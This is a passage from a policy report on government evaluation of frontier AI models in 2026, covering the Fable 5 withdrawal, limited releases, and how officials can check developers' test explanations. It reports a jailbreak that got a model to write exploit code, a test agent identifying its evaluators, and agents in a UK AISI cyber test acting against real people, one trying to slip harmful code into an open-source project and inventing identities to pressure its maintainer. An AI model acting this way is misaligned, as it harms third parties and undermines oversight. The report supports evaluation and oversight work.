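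The trial is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than its main result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting that effect. The laboratory was already equipped and participants did the tasks separately, so the trial also didn't test whether a novice could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project.

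Newer models could give quite different results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 percent on the virology test, clearly above o3's 44 percent, but the trial can't be used to estimate how that gain would affect success in the laboratory. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they might remove one of the main obstacles the novices faced. They might also help other people more. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and concluded that it could substantially help some users, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. An official should therefore accept the trial as good evidence that test scores can overstate the help novices get, but ask for a new trial before applying this one's figures to a current model.

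### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for cyber defence. Anthropic had taken both offline by the night of June 12.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. That evening,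 the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. One told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws found in the demonstration it had seen were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5.

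If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report through the company, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. However, the comparison with weaker models doesn't show that the next bypass would be equally harmless. Anthropic's best evidence on that point was that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it also said that someone would probably find one eventually. The two sides could therefore agree on what Amazon had found and still disagree about the danger.

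Officials may have had other reasons. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan write that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had lost officials' trust by giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the order gave no basis for the restrictions, though it cited laws on technology that could help an adversary's military intelligence. If access from China was the main worry, Anthropic's tests of weaker models addressed only part of the government's case.

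The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a denial from a source close to Anthropic, along with the company's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. In the earlier Axios article, a source close to the company said only that the government had been told several times and hadn't objected. Officials and a company can easily leave the same meeting with different understandings of whether the government approved a release or just didn't object to it.

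No public threshold governed the decision. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that its classified testing process couldn't yet have been in place. "The bar that Mythos set" refers to another model, and a developer can't tell from it which test result would be too high. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason, although it also says governments probably need the power to stop truly dangerous models. Officials may have had a classified standard, but the public accounts don't mention one.

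Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26, after evaluating "diversion risks" (the danger that a technology ends up in the wrong hands), the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks.

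It isn't clear which of these changes persuaded officials. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the old ones, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, which left governments with no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic benefits from that low score and helped write the scale, so governments should have a say in the scale too. The scale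 also grades jailbreaks one at a time, so it doesn't account for the chance that someone will soon find a worse one.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened before GPT-5.6 was released, apparently not in response to any particular jailbreak or incident. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners while the government built its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a preview for around 20 organisations, a figure from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

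OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below its published Critical threshold. However, some of the model's results support the government's comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, while using about a third as many output tokens. The model could therefore be "Mythos-like" and still fall below the Critical threshold.

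OpenAI partly accepted the case for caution. It wrote that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But it opposed making government-controlled access the norm, because delaying release also keeps the model from people who defend computer systems. The administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Both concerns are reasonable, and how to weigh them depends on how quickly defenders could use the extra weeks to fix their systems.

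How free OpenAI was to refuse is also debatable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier made such requests "voluntary" in name only. Axios' source said OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before that action, so fear of the same treatment may not have been its only motive.

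On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI published its full system card the next day. The public accounts don't include the government's test results or the results that would have kept the model restricted. Another developer with a similar model would learn that officials might ask for a delay of about two weeks, but wouldn't know how to avoid it.

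In August, OpenAI held back its next model, Astra, because early tests had made it seem more likely that the model would reach the top level of hacking ability in the company's framework, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI's definition of that level is open to argument because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". But OpenAI had published the definition before testing Astra, so officials could ask which part of it the model might meet and what evidence would settle the matter.

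## Checking the developer's explanation

Officials who want to know whether a model meets part of a company's definition will usually have to ask the company's engineers. The engineers can answer every question honestly and still leave officials with the wrong impression.

### How a true explanation can mislead

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its own models, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly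 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

The company with the hacking test can choose its comparisons in the same way. With the small token budget, its model solved 11 of the 39 working tasks, just over a third as many as the professionals and more than twice as many as the previous model. An official who hears only the comparison with professionals will worry much less than one who also hears the comparison with the previous model.

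The company can also choose which transcripts to show. The model failed in 164 of its 200 runs. An engineer who wants to show a typical failure could pick a run in which the model kept repeating a useless command, instead of one in which it ran out of tokens when it was close to the flag. The transcript would be genuine, and officials would probably remember it longer than a table of results.

Explanations that the company finds after seeing the results need particular care, because it might have explained the opposite result just as plausibly. Suppose the engineers say that the model failed its network attacks because it loses track of which computers it has already broken into. An official can ask what else should be true if that explanation is right. A model that loses track should do worse on larger networks, and extra tokens shouldn't help it much. But extra tokens let the model solve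 two of the network tasks, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

A company also has more reason to look for faults in alarming results than in reassuring ones. Suppose another test has a score of 12 out of 40, and one in ten successes and one in ten failures were scored wrongly. If the company checks only the 12 successes, it will remove about one and report 11. If it also checked the 28 failures, it would find about three that should have counted as successes, and the corrected score would be about 14. Checking only the successes therefore makes the score less accurate, even though each correction is right.

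Over several submissions, officials may come to depend on the company's categories. If its reports always sort hacking into web, cryptography, reverse engineering and network tasks, officials may stop asking about attacks that fit none of these, such as tricking employees by email.

Officials would probably make worse mistakes without the developer's help. Left alone with 200 transcripts, they might count a task that never started as evidence that the model can't attack networks, or mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They could also overestimate the danger, for example by missing the leftover answer file, and they would have no way to know which kind of mistake they had made. This is a good reason to hear the developer's explanation, but officials can form their own view first, then hear the explanation and check it.

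### Checks, roughly in order of cost

The easiest check is for officials to write down their own reading of the results before the developer explains them. One page is enough to say what they think the score means, how sure they are and what would change their minds. Ideally, two officials do this separately. After the explanation, they can compare their new view with the page and list what changed it. If a fact changed it, such as the broken network task, they can verify that fact. If they can't name a fact, they may only have been swayed by the company's tone. This check takes an hour or two, but it can't show which reading was right, and the written submission has already influenced the first one.

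Next, officials can draw transcripts at random and read them. If the company misgraded 5 percent of its transcripts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one misgraded transcript (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954), and officials should expect about three. The company's one-page account offered 40 transcripts of failed runs. If 5 percent of the failures were misgraded, the chance that those 40 include at least one would be about 87 percent.

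A clean sample of 60 therefore suggests that the error rate is below about 5 percent, but it doesn't rule out rarer errors. If the company misgraded only 1 percent of runs, the same sample would miss the problem more than half the time. The calculation assumes that readers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the chance of catching a 5 percent error rate falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. Runs can use millions of tokens, so nobody will read 60 of them word for word. UK AISI has released a free tool called Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Officials have to draw the sample themselves from what should be a complete list of runs, and they still can't find a run that the company left off it.

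Recomputing the scores from the item-level results can take less time than reading transcripts, if the company provides the whole list in a usable form. This check catches arithmetic mistakes, tasks left out of the total, and confusion between tasks solved and runs that succeeded. The hacking result, for example, could be reported as 12 of 40 tasks or 36 of 200 runs. Officials can also regroup the tasks to see whether a different breakdown leads to a different conclusion. But any wrong grades in the list will carry over into the recomputed score.

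Rerunning a sample of the tasks tests whether the results can be reproduced on the model the government can access. The company's model solved five tasks on every attempt, so it should solve nearly all of them again. If it doesn't, the version, scaffold or settings have probably changed. A failed rerun is weaker evidence of a change when the model originally solved the task on only one attempt in five, because a single rerun would fail 80 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. Reruns with a larger token budget can also reveal weak elicitation. Reruns can't reveal a fault in the tasks themselves, and if officials use the company's scaffold, any bugs in it will affect their results too.

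Secret government tests deal with that problem by using tasks the company has never seen. They can reveal that a model was trained on tasks similar to the company's, or that the company chose an easy test. UK AISI points out that government evaluators can also build national security information into their tests, which outside evaluators usually can't. But a difference between the model's scores on the company's and the government's tests may only mean that one set of tasks is harder. To find out, officials can run an older public model on both sets. If it solves a quarter of each, the sets are probably about equally hard for models of that kind.

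A secret test may not stay secret, since the company usually runs the computers that receive the questions. The model may also work out who is testing it. When UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the institute's countermeasures. New tests can also turn out to be too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

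The most expensive check is to bring in a second team to judge the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic was using in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning. An official who relied only on Anthropic's report would have had less reason to ask about that threshold.

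Reviewers can also be wrong or change their minds, so it helps to keep earlier versions of their reviews. When METR (2026) revised its review of Anthropic's February report, it published both the original and the update, with an appendix listing the differences. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report too.

Agreement between two teams means less if both relied on the same records. METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models used the company's data and interviews with its staff, and METR didn't test the unreleased models itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks. A government can't put that much work into every submission. It could do the first three checks every time, and the others only when a result is close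 to a threshold or those checks cast doubt on it.

### How drug regulators check a company's analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with companies that test their own products and want the results interpreted favourably. A company seeking approval for a new drug sends the agency data on individual patients as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians can then rerun the company's main calculations and try different ones.

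In 2000, a medical journal published results from two large trials suggesting that the painkiller celecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months of treatment, but the trials had run longer. The FDA had the rest of the data, and over the full period most of the apparent advantage disappeared. The six-month figures were real, so checking the article's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

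AI officials can copy several parts of this system. They can ask for item-level results in a standard format that their own software can read. They can have the company set out its main analysis before the test, which makes it easier to spot a cut-off chosen later. They can also assign the recalculation to staff who haven't been negotiating with the company.

The FDA's strongest advantage, and one that is harder to copy, is that a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without its approval, so the agency can insist on missing data and wait for it. CAISI and UK AISI can only ask for missing data. A standard drug review also takes most of a year, while an AI evaluator may have a few weeks. And a developer can change its model the day before release, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same throughout the review.

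AI officials have one advantage over the FDA, which can't repeat a trial with thousands of patients to check the result. AI officials can rerun a hacking task for about $10 if they have access to the right model, so they have less reason to settle for reanalysing the company's data.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators can also check an explanation by working inside the company that produces it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wanted evaluators to see that material and report reasoned conclusions about the risks.

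Anthropic supplied the six-person team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has done so and whether a finding depends heavily on the redacted material.

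METR's early experience suggests that the right to publish is less useful than it sounds. METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

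Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method after the company's comments. But the review relied on a single internal document, so it probably contained fewer secrets to redact. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may have to publish less of their evidence.

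Working inside the company also exposes evaluators to the staff's impressions, which can be badly wrong. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Evaluators who had accepted the staff's impressions might have reported a much larger speedup.

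METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR says on its website that several developers have given it access and free usage, and it also lists a partnership with UK AISI and technical help for the EU AI Office. A government that brings in METR as its second team should remember that METR needs the companies' goodwill to do much of its other work.

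### Could government evaluators work this way?

Anthropic has likened the METR team to bank examiners. Federal examiners have long had desks inside the largest American banks, where they work under laws that entitle them to see the banks' records. METR, however, is at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment.

Government evaluators inside an AI company could avoid some of METR's problems. They could read the evidence that the company redacts from public reports and tell other officials whether it supports the conclusions. They could watch engineers interpret a test before anyone had settled on an official explanation, and learn whether any disagreed. They would also hear about models that the company uses internally but never releases. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says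 that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, which makes this access more valuable.

Banking history also gives reasons for caution. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office, even though federal examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld some information from the examiners and that they had failed to follow up on warning signs in the information they had. Examiners who work with the same people for years may also start to see problems as those people do. A company may fear that resident officials will pass what they see to other agencies for unrelated purposes, especially if it is in a dispute with the government.

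A sensible trial would be to place two or three officials inside a company for a few months around a major release, with written limits on what they may pass on. Colleagues who never visit could read the company's submission separately and write down their conclusions before hearing from those officials. If the two groups disagreed, the government would learn something about either the submission or how working inside the company affects officials' judgment. Without a law requiring access, however, the company could end the visit as soon as it became uncomfortable.

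### Staff, pay and conflicts of interest

All of this work needs staff, and CAISI has few. The Next Web put the number at fewer than 200 in May 2026, compared with tens of thousands of researchers at the companies CAISI tests. CAISI's reported budget of $10 million a year would pay 200 people only $50,000 each, so either the core technical team is much smaller than 200 or other budgets pay for many of the staff.

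Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has more money but still pays less than the private sector. They think it has nevertheless brought top technical people into government, and call them its most critical asset. They also warn against giving the staff too many jobs. Checking explanations takes experienced engineers away from building new tests, which are needed more urgently as existing tests become saturated.

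The people best able to spot misleading explanations have often worked for the companies that write them. A former employee may own shares, hope to return or feel loyal to old colleagues, and selling the shares removes only the first of these conflicts. Collin Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock before the White House removed him from CAISI. Governments need a clear rule so that experts know beforehand what they must sell, which companies they can't assess and for how long. If governments exclude everyone with a past connection, they will lose much of the expertise they need.

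Security clearance requirements shrink the pool further. Vetting can take months, and the US government generally gives clearances only to citizens, while many AI researchers in the country are foreign nationals. CAISI could have uncleared staff check the scores and transcripts, and cleared staff compare the results with classified intelligence. The two groups would need a way to ask each other questions, because an uncleared engineer might see that the model was good at one step of an attack without knowing that real attackers find that step hardest.

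Evaluators also have to protect what companies give them. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, later probed its systems, and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses. Any government evaluator that collects several companies' secrets will be a more attractive target than METR was.

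### When the government's own tests are unsafe

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, according to the incident report quoted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

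The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described the changes as the first phase of the work.

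The pause was reasonable, but while a government can't run its most demanding tests, it has to rely more on the developer's results and explanation of them. In late September, the White House's request to withhold new models from the institute increased this reliance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it took 17 days to restore access. Tighter internet controls can also make a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. A government evaluator should tell the developer about such limits and record them beside its score, as it would expect the developer to do.

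### Who checks the NSA?

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this puts too much authority in one place, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch errors. If the NSA's benchmark had a faulty task or its testers used a weak scaffold, the NSA would have to catch the mistake itself. The agency has also used Anthropic's Mythos, so it has an interest in getting powerful models as well as judging them.

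The current arrangement has advantages, though they would matter little if the standard were wrong. The people who wrote the standard understand it best, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A single agency can also decide faster, which matters when the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Many already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Government agencies with cleared staff would still make the final decision.

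The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department. That may be too optimistic about time, since an assessor who needed two weeks would use up almost half of the 30 days. The centers would also have a conflict of interest. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing and paying the assessors who check its own agency's work. A center might readily report a broken task but be much more reluctant to say that the NSA had set the wrong threshold.

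The government could try the idea on past decisions before adopting it. It could give one center the classified criteria and the test records for several models that the NSA has already judged, but withhold the verdicts. If the center reached a different verdict on some models, it and the NSA could work out whether the cause was a mistake in the testing or a standard that competent teams could interpret differently.

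## Deciding what to tell the public

After a confidential review, officials have to decide how much of it to publish. In the hacking example, the company's own public report on March 1 will describe outside evaluators' involvement. If CAISI publishes nothing, the public will have only the company's account of CAISI's work.

### Five forms of publication

The table shows what CAISI could publish about the hacking test, from least to most.

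| What CAISI publishes | What outsiders can verify | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing. They can't tell a good result from a bad one, or from no review at all. | Nothing, unless someone leaks the results |
| The fact of the review: "CAISI tested this model in January and February." | That the review happened, and on which version if CAISI gives its ID | The existence of an unreleased model, if CAISI publishes before March 1 |
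| A conclusion: "With its safeguards off, the model can attack some weakly defended networks." | Very little at first. Later they can compare it with how people use the model. | Which model an attacker might want |
| A summary with methods: 15 of 39 tasks solved, the token budget, the baselines and the known faults | Whether the conclusion follows from the figures, and whether they can reproduce results on public tests | The model's rough ability and the kinds of test the government uses |
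| A redacted report, with results for each task and transcripts without the attack steps | The reasoning as well, and where officials removed something | Details that a rival or attacker might piece together |

Announcing only that a review took place is the option most likely to mislead the public. In July, Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026). That statement would be equally true if officials had found serious faults, so anyone announcing a review should say that it isn't an endorsement. Even basic facts about testing can disappear from public view. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

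A published conclusion needs to include the test conditions behind it. The example model solved 3 of 39 tasks with its safeguards on, and 15 with them off and a larger token budget. An official could truthfully write either "the released product gave little help" or "the model can attack networks on its own", which would give readers opposite impressions.

A short summary can prevent this. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts. The institutes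 explained that this network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in.

Outsiders can check some of this. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, so other researchers could run ExploitBench on it. They can't repeat the simulated network test unless the institutes share the network. They also can't easily repeat the results for the American comparison models, because the institutes tested those with safeguards disabled. Publishing the methods therefore makes an assessment easier to check when the model is open, while readers of an assessment of a closed model can examine the reasoning but mostly have to trust the figures.

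### What happened to CAISI's reports

It's unclear whether CAISI is still allowed to publish an assessment of an American model. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. In a letter later that month (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on Chinese models helps businesses avoid unsafe ones.

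The later Associated Press story about a complete halt, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), did not account for CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. On July 17, just over five weeks after the reported order, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It published a one-page summary and a 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later.

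Judging by NIST's list of publications, the only models CAISI has reported on since June are Chinese. That would fit a ban on reports about American models, but it doesn't prove one exists, because CAISI had published little about individual American models before June either. Its best-known reports on them, joint tests with Britain of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. If the June order covered all model reports, it had lapsed or gained exceptions by mid-July, but a narrower ban may still be in force.

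The one-sided record is a problem whatever its cause. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with. A hospital choosing between American models can't tell from that which has the better safeguards. And if an agency reports only on foreign models, readers may suspect that it is promoting domestic companies, even if every figure is right.

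### How Britain publishes

UK AISI publishes much more about American models. Its July study of cheating reported a separate rate for each of five named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its Frontier AI Trends Report pools results from many models and names few of them. The institute has long used both approaches. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it referred to the five models only by colours.

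A minister or a hospital can learn from pooled results how quickly the best models are improving at hacking, which may be all they need to plan their defences. But pooled results don't help a customer choose a product, and a developer or outside researcher can't dispute a result without knowing which model it belongs to. Anonymity is weak protection when only a few companies build the leading models, since a high score and a date may be enough to identify the model.

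UK AISI also withholds some results. Ilott and Leung, writing as the institute's leaders in *Our First Year*, said it can't publish everything because its results often contain sensitive material, but they disclosed that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. A count like this helps outsiders work out how many evaluations they haven't seen. A list of the models would be more useful, because readers could tell whether UK AISI never tested a model or tested it and withheld the results.

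Naming models doesn't seem to have driven companies away. The interruption in September, which Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), followed the White House's request, so it is weak evidence of how companies react to publication.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The main legal dispute over secrecy in the United States is about the rules for reviewing models, not the results. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the text of the voluntary testing framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis. It sued them on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*.

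Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't find out why they were left out. The group wanted the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models.

The government released 132 pages in September, but had redacted nearly everything. They revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30, the government refused that too, despite the agreement, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages,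 and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them with the exemptions that the government claimed under the Freedom of Information Act:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security (Exemption 1), the 2015 cyber information-sharing law (Exemption 3), internal deliberations and privilege (Exemption 5) |
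| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Exemption 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | Exemptions 1 and 3, confidential commercial information (Exemption 4) |

**Security.** Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information. In August, a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October, the government was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework in between, or the first official may have been wrong, and a judge would probably want to know which. The security argument is easier to understand for the partner list, because a foreign spy could use the list to find companies that have an unreleased hacking model. The 2015 law protects information about cyber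 threats and defences, so it seems a poor fit for both the framework and the list.

**Commercial confidentiality.** The government claimed Exemption 4 only for the 28 messages. It said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This protection may reassure developers, but it keeps the public from seeing who got early access to a powerful model and whether officials chose them fairly. The government didn't claim Exemption 4 for the framework, so commercial confidentiality doesn't explain why the framework is hidden.

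**Deliberations.** Exemption 5 lets officials exchange drafts and legal advice in private, so it fits the draft executive order well. It is harder to apply to a finished framework, because courts have long refused to let agencies use its protection for deliberations to hide rules they have adopted. The government also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has filed his own request, disputes that the agencies have executive privilege, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

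Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims as of November 6. If Protect Democracy wins, the public may learn how the reviews work, but it won't see any model's results, because the group didn't request them.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some results would help attackers, and leading critics of the White House accept it. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) agrees that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The dispute is therefore about whether to disclose the rules, the participants and the conclusions.

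The administration's defenders have also argued that the framework is still changing. But governments often publish documents they expect to revise, as NIST did with its draft evaluation guidance. Because the framework affects release dates, changes to it matter especially to the companies that have to plan around it, including those that officials haven't invited to see it.

Secrecy can also stop developers from training for the tests or aiming to score just below a threshold, which is a good reason to hide tasks and some scoring details from them. But it does little to justify hiding the framework from the public. According to Protect Democracy, the government has already shared the framework with a select group of AI companies, which are the ones in a position to game the tests.

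A third argument is that a developer that expects a damaging headline may hand over fewer transcripts or none. Nobody has measured this effect on AI companies. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer doesn't see a stronger, more visible evaluator as a threat. But a developer could easily support an evaluator in general and still object when it publishes a bad result about the developer's own model.

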